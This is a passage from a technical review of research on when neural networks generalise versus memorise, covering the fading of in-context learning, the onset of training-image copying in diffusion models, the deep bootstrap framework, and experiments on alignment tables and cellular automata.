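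$$\mathcal{L} \approx c_3\, e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2}$$

where c₃ is the average of e^(−φ) over the dataset, and φ is the MLP's score in favour of the right label. It starts near 1 and falls as the MLP memorises. The two terms pull w in opposite directions, and they balance when

$$w\,e^{w} = \frac{c_3}{\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.001, the strength they used to produce fading in the simplified network, w settles at about 5.2 when c₃ is 1. The attention head then multiplies the odds of the right label by about 190 and slows memorising by about the same factor. When c₃ falls to 0.01, w is 1.7. When c₃ equals λ, w is about 0.6 and the attention head improves the odds by a factor of less than 2, so copying has largely disappeared. The network has gradually memorised answers that it could already copy, and weight decay has then removed the copying mechanism.

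In the full Transformer, Nguyen and Reddy saw fading only when they applied stronger weight decay to the attention head than to the MLP. Their explanation may apply to fading in general, but they have not shown that it holds for ordinary training, where all the weights usually get the same decay.

### Are the two parts independent?

Everything so far assumes that one part of the network copies, another recalls, and they affect each other only through the loss. Nguyen and Reddy adopted this assumption without deriving it from the full Transformer, but they found a way to test it. Once a network can copy, its loss on new items should be about e^(−w). On familiar items with no match in the sequence, the attention head picks up the label of some other item, which is wrong half the time, so the loss should be about w/2. If the parts are independent, each loss can be calculated from the other,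 and a copying loss of 0.01 implies a recall loss of about 2.3. In runs where copying faded, the measured losses followed this relationship closely.

The assumption fails in the network studied by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They trained a two-layer Transformer on handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each sequence had two labelled characters and then a third to classify, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two but was usually a different drawing. In-context learning appeared and later faded, as expected, but a hybrid replaced it. The network recalled which label went with the final character but could use this only if the label was present in the sequence. When the label was missing, accuracy was 0.08%.

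Both strategies used the same second layer. Singh and colleagues took networks from many points in training and replaced their second layer with the one from the end of the run. Except in the earliest part of training, this hardly changed the networks' behaviour, even when they were still learning in context. The switch between strategies took place in the first layer. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of competition for the first layer and cooperation through the shared second layer "coopetition".

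The sharing helped in-context learning develop. When the researchers randomised the labels between sequences, so that only in-context learning could work, the network made almost no progress for a long time, but it learned quickly once they gave it a second layer from the end of an ordinary training run. A second layer from a network that had only ever learned the hybrid strategy also worked if they took it after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences. Before that the layer was not ready, and after that it had apparently become too specialised. The hybrid strategy didn't need similar help, since it developed at about the usual time even when they blocked in-context learning completely.

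This complicates the measurement of T_gen. Memorising may delay learning of the rule by reducing the loss they share, but it may also speed it up by building a part that the rule needs. Giving a network new items at every step, as Nguyen and Reddy did, removes both effects. In the network of Singh and colleagues, this control would make in-context learning look much slower than it is in ordinary training. Their main network had no MLP, so both strategies had to use the attention layers, which may be why they shared so much. But adding MLPs gave similar results in the main setting.

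To capture both kinds of interaction, Singh and colleagues wrote down a simple loss function:

$$\mathcal{L} = (L_1 + \mu)\,L_2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\rVert^2\lVert d\rVert^2$$

L₁ and L₂ are the errors of in-context learning and of the hybrid strategy. Both depend on shared vectors that represent the second layer. L₁ also depends on a vector a, and L₂ on a vector d. The last term penalises a network for developing both a and d. The vector d is eight times as long as a, which makes the hybrid slower to learn. If μ is above zero, in-context learning can't bring the loss to zero by itself, so the network learns it first and then replaces it with the hybrid. If μ is zero, the network keeps the faster strategy, in-context learning.

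In the real task, in-context learning is at a disadvantage because it has to match two different drawings of the same character. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by showing the same drawing twice, and in-context learning then lasted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer Transformer, though it faded slowly in that network even without the change. According to this experiment, the faster strategy comes first, but it can last only if it also fits the training data as well as the slower one.

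### Two thresholds in one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, tried to reconcile the evidence for limited time with the evidence for limited capacity. Their task comes from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024). Each training sequence is a random walk among ten states, and the network has to predict the next state. Each walk follows a Markov chain, which is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Training uses the same K chains throughout.

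A network can generalise by looking for earlier occurrences of the current state and counting what came next, which works for any chain. It can memorise by storing all K tables, working out from the sequence which one is in use, and looking up the probabilities. Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds:

| Number of chains | What the network does |
|---|---|
| below about 94 | memorises without learning to count what follows the current state |
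| about 94 to 7,000 | generalises first and memorises later |
| above about 7,000 | generalises and never memorises (extrapolated) |

They attribute the lower threshold to speed. The network learns to generalise at about the same time whatever the number of chains, but memorising takes longer when there are more chains to store. In their explanation, the network's prediction is a mixture

$$\hat{p} = \vartheta\, \hat{p}_a + (1-\vartheta)\, \hat{p}_b$$

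of the predictions from two mechanisms. Training raises ϑ if mechanism a is currently the better predictor. But ϑ also scales the gradient that a receives, while b receives a share 1 − ϑ. A small early lead therefore increases itself, even if the other mechanism would have been better in the end. This is a stronger form of suppression than in the model of Nguyen and Reddy, since the weaker mechanism loses part of its gradient even when there is plenty of error left to correct. It also fits the results near the threshold, where 64 seeds with 94 chains again split into two groups.

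Gibson and colleagues then changed the two speeds separately. They first slowed the generalising mechanism by altering the gradient for part of the first layer, without changing the network's design or how it calculates its predictions. Memorising should then remain faster up to a larger number of chains, and the threshold did roughly double. They then sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the chain in use, and the threshold rose about tenfold. Both shifts are in the direction the speed-race account predicts.

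The first experiment is more convincing because changing the gradient affects only how fast the network learns. Telling the network which chain is in use speeds up memorising but also changes the task, because it removes a step that memorising requires. Both changes raised the threshold, and both results come from four seeds. Gibson and colleagues did not test whether faster generalising or slower memorising would lower the threshold. Even so, altering the gradient comes very close to the experiment still missing for modular division.

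The evidence for the upper threshold is less direct because memorising becomes extremely slow near it. Gibson and colleagues measured how long networks generalised before they began to memorise. This time grew with the number of chains, and they extrapolated that it would become infinite at about 7,000. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that networks memorised, gave about 5,000. They suspect that the threshold exists because the layers that turn a stored chain into predictions don't have enough capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising mechanism, removing one of these hidden layers lowered the threshold tenfold, whereas adding a layer to the part that identifies the chain made almost no difference.

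Between the thresholds, generalising fades in the Markov task for a simpler reason than in the copying task. A short sequence is often enough to identify the chain but not to estimate its whole table of probabilities, so a network that has stored the tables makes better predictions in training. Gradient descent therefore keeps moving the network towards storing them, as long as they fit. In the copying task, copying already gives the right answer, so weight decay has to remove it.

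### A trade-off between fit and complexity

The switch between the two solutions can also be explained without describing any mechanism inside the network. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treated training as a process of weighing evidence. Reddy is one of the authors of this paper too. In their theory, a network starts with a preference for simple solutions and gradually gives more weight to whichever solution fits the training data better. The log odds in favour of memorising after t steps are

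$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta C$$

ΔL is how much better the memorising solution fits the training data than the generalising one, and ΔC is how much more complex it is. When the number of training steps, t, is small, the ΔC term dominates and the network generalises. As t grows, the ΔL term overtakes it and the network memorises. Adding more tasks makes the memorising solution more complex, which delays the switch to memorising.

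Wurgaft and colleagues calculated each solution's complexity by compressing its code and the data it has to store, without looking inside any network. They fitted only three numbers for each setting: α, γ and a power applied to the complexities. The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs on three tasks, including one modelled on Nguyen and Reddy's, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression and 92% agreement on the labelling task. The theory also predicted that the time before fading would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. This held in the task where they tested it, although the last two networks faded later than predicted. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) explains fading by a similar trade-off between loss and complexity, using a different theory.

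These results partly answer the complaint that "learned faster" explains nothing, because complexity gives a reason why memorising should be slower with more tasks. But the trade-off doesn't replace the account based on speeds. When Gibson and colleagues altered the gradient for one part of the network, the threshold doubled, although the two solutions fit the data as well as before and were no more or less complex. The formula could match this result only with new fitted values. It also predicts a smooth blend of the two solutions near the threshold, whereas Nguyen and Reddy found that individual networks mostly learned one or the other. The trade-off seems to describe the usual course of training accurately, but it doesn't include everything that determines that course.

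In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) question whether memorisation and generalisation are separate solutions. In their task, each sequence shows inputs and outputs related by a hidden set of coefficients, and the network must predict the output for a new input. The training data use a limited number of these sets. A memorising network matches the sequence to one of the sets it has seen, while a generalising network estimates the coefficients from the sequence itself.

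Turnbull and Simon analysed kernel regression, which combines fixed features and so can't build new mechanisms during training. It learns the simple parts of a function before the complicated parts. They showed that the simple parts of the memorising solution are approximately the generalising solution, and they describe generalising as an underfitted version of memorising. Learning the complicated parts then pulls each estimate towards the nearest set of coefficients seen in training. In-context learning therefore appears and then fades in this model, even though no second mechanism competes with it.

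The complicated parts depend on how far the training sets depart from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. If the departure is small enough, even a very small number of sets should suffice. Turnbull and Simon chose four sets of three coefficients to keep the departure small. A network with fixed features generalised almost perfectly and had still not memorised the four sets after a billion training sequences.

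Turnbull and Simon also tested ordinary 12-layer Transformers, which can learn new features, on 256 sets of coefficients. All the networks generalised at first, but those trained on sets drawn in the usual way later began to memorise. When they reduced kurtosis, one measure of departure from the bell shape, memorising began later. When they removed it altogether, the network went on generalising for the whole of training. The number of sets was the same in every case, so having more to store can't explain the change.

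These experiments are compatible with the claim about order, because they can be read as slowing memorisation without changing how easy the rule is to learn. But in the kernel model, the rule disappears because training adds further terms to it, and no rival solution suppresses it. Turnbull and Simon expect the same for other kinds of in-context learning, but have shown it only for linear regression.

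## When generalisation comes first: image generators and classifiers

Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, also generalise first and memorise later. Researchers add random noise to training images, in amounts from barely visible to overwhelming, and train the network to estimate that noise. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and use the network to remove a little at a time until a picture remains.

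A network that fitted its training set perfectly would only reproduce training images. Call a clean image x and the random noise z. The network sees u = ρx + σz, where σ sets the amount of noise and ρ² + σ² = 1. The estimate of the clean image that gives the lowest training loss is a weighted average of the training images:

$$\hat{x}(u) = \sum_k w_k x_k, \qquad w_k \propto e^{-\lVert u - \rho x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

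Suppose two training images are at squared distances of 1.0 and 1.2 from the noisy one. With σ² = 0.5, their weights are 55% and 45%, so the estimate blends them. With σ² = 0.01, the closer image has 99.995% of the weight. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, point out that with a perfect fit, the end of generation therefore becomes a search for the nearest training image.

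No formula defines a face, so memorising and generalising need different tests here from those for division. Memorising means generating near copies of training images. The usual test counts a generated image as a copy if its distance to the closest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second closest. Generalising means generating new images that could have come from the same source as the training set. Researchers usually judge this by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of thousands of generated images with those of real ones and is lower when the two match more closely.

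### New faces first, copies later

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, shrunk to 32×32 pixels in greyscale. They varied the number of training images, n, from 128 to 32,768. Their main network had about 4 million weights. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 faces and measured the FID and the share that were copies.

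The FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of training images, n. Copies appeared later, after about 300n steps. With 1,024 training images, for example, none of the network's faces were copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% were at 1.62 million.

Bonnaire and colleagues call the two times τ_gen and τ_mem. These times are similar to T_gen and T_mem, but both come from the same run on real images, without a random-label control.

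Training can safely stop at any point between τ_gen and τ_mem. With the rounded figures above, this window is 300n − 100,000 steps long:

| Training images | τ_gen (steps) | τ_mem (steps) | Safe window (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100,000 | 75,000 | none |
| 500 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 |
| 4,000 | 100,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,100,000 |

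Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 images doubles τ_mem but leaves τ_gen unchanged, so the window between them becomes two and a half times as long. Below about 330 images there is no window, because the model starts copying training images before the faces it generates reach their best quality.

Increasing n therefore delays memorisation without delaying generalisation, which no experiment on modular division has done. A network stopped at 400,000 steps would already be copying its training images if it had 1,000 of them, but not if it had 2,000. This is good evidence that timing determines the outcome, although extra images also give the network more information about faces.

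In modular division, widening a network shortened T_mem much more than T_gen, so size could change which came first. But in image generators, Bonnaire and colleagues found that τ_gen and τ_mem were both inversely proportional to width. Doubling the width halved both the time the network took to produce good faces and the time it took to begin copying, so the number of training images at which the two times are equal hardly changed. They tested only three widths, in networks of 1 million to 16 million weights, and the pattern may not hold for much larger networks.

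Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found that τ_mem is proportional to the size of the training set. Their main network had about 500 million weights, and they trained it on between 2,048 and 16,384 colour pictures from CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the share of generated pictures that were copies ranged from 100% for the smaller sets to 1% for the largest. Stopping training on 16,384 pictures at τ_mem gave an FID of 5.4 and no copies. They found the same linear relationship in a text diffusion model and in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, which they trained further on up to 8,192 captioned images.

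Favero and colleagues also tested their law by fitting it to sets of at most 2,048 pictures and predicting τ_mem for a set of 16,384. The prediction was within 12% of the measured time. In this test, τ_mem was the time at which the loss on held-out pictures exceeded the training loss by a fixed amount. This gap is easier to measure than copying, but it is not quite the same thing.

Another of their experiments tested whether the early images depend on the particular training set. They trained two networks on non-overlapping sets of 2,048 celebrity faces, then generated images from both, starting from the same random noise. Before τ_mem, the networks generated almost identical faces. After τ_mem, the faces diverged, each moving towards its own network's training set. The early faces were not always coherent, so the networks had learned something general about faces, but not everything.

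### Training steps or repeated images?

One obvious explanation for the linear law is that copying may simply begin after the network has seen each image a fixed number of times. Bonnaire and colleagues used at most 512 images per step in their main runs, so each image comes up less often when the training set is larger. At 300n steps, a network with batches of 512 has seen each image about 154,000 times, whatever the size of the set.

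To test this, they used every training image at every step, with sets of 128 to 512 images. If repetition were the cause, copying should have begun at the same step for every set. But τ_mem was still proportional to n, so the network needed four times as many passes over a set of 512 images as over a set of 128 before it began to copy. They found the same with up to 4,096 points drawn from two bell-shaped clusters.

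Favero and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and changed the batch size instead. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 128 examples, using batch sizes from 8 to 128. Batches of 8 used each example one-sixteenth as often as batches of 128, but the network began to overfit after about the same number of steps.

Both tests used small datasets, and the second used a very simple network, so they don't prove that repetition never matters. A dataset that contains several copies of one image differs from these tests, because the copies also give that image a larger share of the loss.

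Bonnaire and colleagues replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, a common alternative that adapts the step size for each weight. Both τ_gen and τ_mem then came after far fewer steps, but τ_mem was still proportional to n.

### Fast and slow directions

Bonnaire and colleagues explain the two times with a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has one hidden layer with fixed random incoming weights, so training adjusts only the output weights. Its loss is shaped like a many-dimensional bowl, steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. As in the theory of Liu and colleagues, the error in each direction shrinks exponentially, so a direction whose error shrinks at rate r takes about 1/r to learn.

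When the network has many more hidden units than training examples, the directions that matter fall into two separate groups. The fast group captures the overall shape of the data, at rates that don't depend on the number of training examples, n. The slow group captures the peculiarities of individual examples, at rates roughly proportional to 1/n. Doubling the training set therefore roughly halves the speed of memorising without changing the speed of generalising.

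A simple argument suggests why the slow rates behave like this. The training loss is an average over n images, so a correction that helps with only one image reduces just 1/n of the loss. A correction that helps with every image benefits from all of them. Favero and colleagues made this argument precise for kernel methods and derived a lower bound on the memorising time:

$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \gtrsim \frac{n}{\sigma^{\nu}}$$

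The exponent ν depends on how smooth the features are. Memorisation takes longer at low noise, where the network has to learn a sharp pull towards each training image. In networks with one hidden layer, the measured times grew with n and 1/σ as the bound predicts, even when the networks could change their features.

The same arithmetic explains the batch-size result. An image appears in a batch of B with probability B/n and has a weight of 1/B when it does, so its average contribution per step is 1/n, whatever the batch size.

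This explanation goes beyond the statement that networks learn fast patterns first, because it gives a cause for the two speeds. It also doesn't require generalisation to hold memorisation back. In the solvable model, progress in each direction is independent of progress in the others, so memorisation comes late because it is slow. It is unknown whether this is also true of large image generators, because their features change during training.

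### What happens if training continues

In modular division, the stored answers and the rule both fit the training set, so weight decay can later replace the stored answers with the rule. In a diffusion model, copying has a lower training loss than generalising. Gradient descent therefore keeps moving the network towards copying after it has learned to generate good images, and it ends up copying if training lasts long enough. Networks that learned Markov chains behaved similarly when they had room to store the chains, because the stored tables gave better predictions. The title of the chapter on diffusion models in Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), describes this as a race, and the outcome depends on when training stops.

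Some networks never reach the slower solution, memorisation. In the solvable model, memorising becomes impossible once there are more training examples than hidden units, however long training lasts. Real image generators probably have a similar limit, but Bonnaire and colleagues did not train long enough to find it. They also cite Yu-Han Wu and others, who found that a large learning rate can prevent a network from settling into memorisation.

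A network can also memorise without ever generalising if its dataset is too small. Favero and colleagues showed this with an artificial language of short symbol strings that follow random grammatical rules. Unlike faces, these strings are either valid or not, so the researchers could check whether a network had learned the rules. In theory, learning all the rules takes about 4,096 examples. With 16,384 examples, the network first generated valid new strings and only much later began to copy its training examples. With 256, the only valid strings it generated were copies. Stopping training early in that case avoids copies but produces strings that break the rules.

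With a deeper grammar and 1,024 examples, the network learned the rules that govern neighbouring symbols but satisfied the rules for the whole string only by copying. A shorter T_gen would not have helped, because the examples did not contain enough information about the deeper rules. Comparing memorisation and generalisation times is useful only when the data are sufficient to learn the rule.

When memorisation appears to start also depends on which sign of it researchers measure. In the face experiments, the gap between training and held-out loss opened some time before copies appeared, although both times were proportional to n. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues found a much longer delay in a kernel model with about as many training examples as dimensions, d. The model learns the overall shape of the data in a time proportional to d. In a time that grows as a higher power of d, its training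 loss falls almost to zero and it no longer captures that shape. The time it takes to start copying training examples grows faster than any power of d. Between those last two times, the model is badly overfitted but generates neither good new samples nor copies.

That model can generate only bell-shaped distributions until it begins to copy, so its middle phase may have no equivalent in a network that generates faces. It still shows that a loss gap does not prove copying, and that τ_mem for the same run can depend heavily on its definition.

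### Some images are copied before others

τ_mem can also differ between classes in the same dataset. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended the solvable model to data with two classes. Each class's timing depended mainly on its variance, or how much its members differ from each other. The network generalised sooner on the class with the higher variance and also memorised it sooner.

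When the two variances were far apart, the safe window, measured as the ratio of τ_mem to τ_gen, was shorter than for a single-class dataset. It shrank further when the high-variance class was rarer. Adding images may therefore widen the window less than the simple law suggests if it also makes the classes less alike.

Changing the mix of classes doesn't solve the problem. If the high-variance class is rare enough, the network learns the low-variance class first. If the high-variance class is very common, the network has few examples of the low-variance class and memorises those first. According to Nicoletti and colleagues, a mix that brings the two classes' generalisation times together pushes their memorisation times apart, and vice versa.

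They then trained image generators on Fashion MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing. Each network learned from 8,000 pictures of sneakers, the class with the lowest variance, and one of the nine other classes. They recorded when a third of the generated pictures in each class were copies. Bags reached this point before sneakers, and the gap tended to be larger for partner classes with higher variance. These experiments measured only when copying began, so the evidence for a shrinking window still comes from the solvable model and simulations of it.

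If classes have different windows, a single stopping time may be too late for some and too early for others. A network could already be copying training images of bags while its images of sneakers are still improving.

Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that memorisation also varies between individual images. In their theory, what a perfectly fitted model generates near a given point depends on how many training images are expected to lie there. If that number is well below one, the model can only reproduce an isolated image, but if it is large, the model can blend several neighbours into something new. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a single network generated both copies and new images, and the copies were more often of training images with few close neighbours. As the dataset grew, copying disappeared first where the images were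 most densely packed.

The theory doesn't include training time, so it doesn't predict when an isolated picture will be copied. But it is consistent with the results on unequal classes, since the members of a varied class lie further apart.

### Classifiers and the "deep bootstrap"

A classifier can fit its training set exactly and still do well on new images, because the fit determines its answers only on the training images. A diffusion model's training inputs include every possible noisy version of every training image, so a perfect fit determines its output everywhere, and the model must copy its training images. For a classifier, it makes sense to ask how much the network learns *before* it has fitted its training set.

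Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, proposed comparing two identical networks. One trains on a limited set and reuses the same examples. The other receives new examples at every step, so it can't gain anything by memorising. The held-out error of the first network after t steps is then

$$\text{error}_{\text{reused}}(t) = \text{error}_{\text{fresh}}(t) + \text{gap}(t)$$

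This is true by definition. The claim that needed testing was that the gap is small until the first network has nearly fitted its training set, defined as reaching 1% training error. If so, a network generalises well because it learns the task quickly, before it reaches that point.

The test required far more pictures than CIFAR-10 contains, so Nakkiran and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate 6 million similar ones and another network to label them. They trained one classifier on 50,000 pictures for 100 epochs and another of the same design on 5 million pictures for one epoch. Both processed the same number of pictures, but the second saw 100 times as many different ones. Even so, they ended training with similar soft errors (one minus the probability that the network gives to the right label) on held-out pictures. Among 500 randomly chosen network designs, the two soft errors often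 differed by less than three percentage points.

The results were similar with photographs of dogs and birds. Here the second network made up to eight passes through 155,000 photographs, with random crops and flips, so its data were only approximately fresh.

The comparison gives a new explanation for why some designs generalise better than others. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors all over a picture. A fully connected network can represent everything a convolutional one can. Both can fit 50,000 training pictures almost perfectly, but the convolutional network does much better on new ones. It also learned much faster from fresh data, and the difference in speed was large enough to account for nearly all of its advantage.

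Adding training data helped mainly because the network took longer to fit it. It also narrowed the gap between the two networks, but this mattered less. Random crops and flips had a similar effect. In the main example, they hardly changed how fast the network learned from fresh data, but they gave the other network longer to learn before it ran out of errors to correct.

This framework is close to the speed-race account, with two differences. The time to fit the training set is measured on pictures with true labels, so it reflects whatever the network has learned about the task and is not T_mem. The framework also doesn't explain why one network learns faster than another. Its main strength is the fresh-data control, which Nguyen and Reddy later used for in-context learning.

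Nakkiran and colleagues reported that the gap was larger with small datasets and without random crops and flips, and that it can be large even in linear regression. The gap also depends on the measure. The two networks' soft errors stayed close, but their losses on held-out pictures became very different because the network that reused its data grew far too confident.

The exact stopping time matters much less for an ordinary image classifier than for a diffusion model, because held-out accuracy is almost flat after the classifier has fitted its training set. It matters more when some labels are wrong. Arpit and colleagues found that networks learn shared patterns before they memorise noise, so held-out error can rise once a network starts to memorise the wrong labels.

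The framework does not cover grokking. It compares the two networks only until the first has nearly fitted its training set, and a grokking network becomes accurate on new examples long after that.

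## Do memorising and rule learning help each other?

Song and Ye timed memorising and rule learning in separate runs, which works best if neither affects the other. But the two solutions can suppress each other or share parts during in-context learning, which casts doubt on that assumption. They could also help each other more directly, since a half-learned rule might leave fewer examples to memorise, and memorising might prepare the weights for the rule. To find out, researchers need to observe both in the same network.

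### A task with a longer answer

The task that So, Lee and No chose in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) comes from biology. The Needleman–Wunsch algorithm finds the best way to line up two strings of DNA letters. A pair of matching letters earns 5 points, a mismatched pair costs 4, and a letter left unpaired costs 5. For the strings CA and AG, it fills in this table:

| | start | A | G |
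|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | −5 | −10 |
| **C** | −5 | −4 | −9 |
| **A** | −10 | 0 | −5 |

Each entry is the best score for the letters up to that row and column. In the first row and column every letter is unpaired, so the score falls by 5 each time. Every other entry is the highest of three candidates:

- the entry diagonally up and to the left, plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they don't
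- the entry above, minus 5
- the entry to the left, minus 5

For the bottom right corner these are −4 − 4 = −8, −9 − 5 = −14 and 0 − 5 = −5, so the entry is −5. The best alignment pairs the two As and leaves C and G unpaired.

In the experiments, each string had five letters, so the table had 36 entries and there were about a million possible pairs of strings. Small Transformers had to write out the whole table, and an answer counted as correct only if every entry was correct. The training sets ranged from 200 to 100,000 examples, and each run lasted up to 50,000 steps.

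### Four bits that no rule predicts

To measure memorising in the same run, So and colleagues added four random bits to the end of each table. These bits stayed fixed throughout training but were unrelated to the strings, so the network could learn them only by memorising. The suffix works like a small random-label control inside the real task.

With small training sets, the network memorised both the tables and the suffixes at about the same time, and held-out accuracy stayed low. With larger sets, it fitted the tables before the suffixes, although a table is much longer than a four-bit suffix. That would be very surprising if it were storing the tables one by one, so it was probably using the rule to produce many of the training answers. This would also explain why the width-64 networks fitted division examples much faster than random ones, but in this experiment both measurements come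 from the same weights.

Early in learning, the three accuracies had a simple relationship:

$$A_T \approx A_V + A_R$$

A_T is training accuracy on the tables, A_V is held-out accuracy on the tables, and A_R is training accuracy on the suffixes. For example, a network that gets 20% of new tables and 10% of the suffixes right should get about 30% of the training tables right. The natural interpretation is that the unfinished rule works equally well on training examples and new ones, and memorising gets a few more of the training examples right.

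This is good evidence that the network starts to learn the rule before it has finished memorising, but it isn't evidence that either process speeds up the other. Suppose the two are independent, with the rule getting 20% of the training tables right and memory getting 10%. Training accuracy would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%, which is hard to tell apart from the simple sum of 30%. Davies and colleagues' formula for combining patterns gives the same result. The simple sum must also fail later in training, since accuracies of 90% and 40% would add up to 130%.

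The sum also doesn't show which tables the network memorised. Storing four bits may be easier or harder than storing whatever the rule still gets wrong. The suffix seems a fair substitute with small training sets, where both took about the same time, but that may not hold for larger ones. For these reasons, So and colleagues use suffix accuracy for comparison, not as a calibrated measure of how much of the table the network has memorised.

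### More data can speed up fitting and slow down generalising

Near the dataset size at which networks first began to generalise, adding examples *reduced* the number of steps to 98% training accuracy. If the networks were only memorising, more examples should have taken longer. A partial rule explains the result. A network with no rule and 2,000 examples must store all 2,000. If 4,000 examples allow it to learn a rule that gets 70% of them right, it has only 1,200 left to store. The "faster memorization" in the paper's title is therefore faster fitting of the training set. Memorising itself became slower, since the suffixes took longer to learn as the dataset grew.

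The second finding is that the number of steps needed to generalise (98% held-out accuracy) was lowest at an intermediate dataset size and rose again for larger datasets. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, by contrast, more data meant fewer steps.

The slowdown appeared in networks with three to six layers and in networks with eight, with different batch sizes, and on a related task that counts the edits needed to turn one string into another. When networks multiplied three-digit numbers directly, the time levelled off instead. When they had to write out the intermediate products for four-digit numbers, larger datasets slowed them down again.

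The result depends on counting steps instead of epochs. With 160 examples per step, an epoch takes about 31 steps for 5,000 examples and 625 for 100,000. Networks with more data needed fewer epochs but more steps. Each step takes about the same amount of computation, so these networks needed more computation overall. The extra steps don't imply lower accuracy at the end of training.

The averages also leave out runs that never reached the threshold, so they would look too good at a dataset size where only the quickest of five runs succeeded. This could exaggerate the advantage of intermediate sizes.

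### Chance patterns in small samples

More data could slow generalisation because it takes longer to memorise. So and colleagues also propose a less obvious cause, which is that small samples contain chance patterns that help a network get started. They tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and its two neighbours' values. The network received a row of 20 cells, with the two ends counting as neighbours, and had to output the next eight rows.

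The three rules they used differ in how well part of the input predicts the new value. The last three columns below show how many bits of information the best choice of one, two or three cells gives about that value. All three cells together always give 1 bit, which is enough to predict it perfectly.

| Rule | A cell becomes 1 if | No cells | One cell | Two cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | it or its right neighbour is 1, but not all three are | 0.046 | 0.094 | 0.75 |
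| 90 | its two neighbours differ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 150 | an odd number of the three are 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Rule 110, five of the eight possible combinations produce a 1, so a network can first do better than chance by always answering 1, then improve by using the value of one cell. Neither step helps under the other two rules.

Networks learned Rule 110 quickly, and the time they needed fell with more data and then levelled off. They rarely generalised on Rule 150. Rule 90 was in between. On small Rule 90 datasets, the networks fitted the training data long before they generalised. On larger ones, they did both at almost the same time, but both took longer as the dataset grew. All three tasks had the same answer length and training settings, so neither can explain the differences.

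Rule 90's zeros are exact only if all rows are equally common. In a random sample they won't be, just as 2,000 coin tosses rarely give exactly 1,000 heads. A single neighbour will therefore predict the new cell slightly better than chance, but this accidental clue weakens as the sample grows. If networks use such clues to get started, a larger sample could slow them down.

In the first test, the researchers deliberately added clues by training networks on rows with 13 to 15 ones. They then tested the networks on ordinary rows. In a row with 14 ones, a cell whose left neighbour is 0 has a 74% chance of becoming 1, compared with 32% if that neighbour is 1. With large datasets, networks trained on these rows learned to handle ordinary rows in far fewer steps.

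However, these clues were much stronger than accidental ones. Calculated from the rule, the best single cell in the first step gives about 0.09 bits, almost the same as for Rule 110. An accidental clue in a random sample of 2,000 rows is expected to give roughly 0.001 bits. The experiment shows that clues can help a network learn a rule, but it doesn't show that clues as weak as the accidental ones help.

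The second test removed the accidental clues. Under Rule 90, each next row can come from four different rows of 20 cells. Flipping every second cell, for example, changes either both neighbours of a cell or neither, so it doesn't affect whether they differ. The researchers used this to build two training sets of 2,000 examples with identical answers but different starting rows. In the balanced set, they paired each starting row with its exact opposite, which removed all single-cell clues from the first step. In the other set, they chose the starting rows at random. Over nine runs on each set, networks took longer on average to fit the balanced one.

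This test used clues of realistic strength, but it measured training accuracy rather than generalisation. The balancing also changed how similar the inputs were. Two rows with the same answer differed in all 20 cells in the balanced set, while about two-thirds of such pairs in the random set differed in only ten. It may be easier for a network to learn the same answer for similar inputs, so we can't tell from this result whether the missing clues caused the delay.

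### Training on random labels can help with the rule

Another experiment makes it less likely that the chance-clue explanation holds generally. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) also found in *Less Data, Faster Training* that small datasets can speed up learning. In one task, they trained a network to tell whether six particular digits in a 20-digit binary string included an odd number of 1s. The network learned the rule in 1,500 steps when trained on 16,384 examples, but needed more than 2,000 when trained on all 1,048,576 possible examples. Every step used the whole dataset, so training on the smaller set also took about a hundred times less computation.

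They then adjusted the small dataset so that no single digit predicted the answer, and learning was as fast as before. For this task at least, the advantage can't come from the single-input clues that the cellular-automaton experiments manipulated.

The researchers explain this by the size of the weights. In a two-layer network, the gradient that reaches the first layer is multiplied by the second layer's weights. These start small, so the first layer, which has to find the right features, learns slowly until they have grown. A small sample has chance imbalances that make the second layer's weights grow faster, even if the imbalances are unrelated to the rule. For a simplified network, the researchers proved that the initial push from these imbalances is proportional to 1/√N for N examples.

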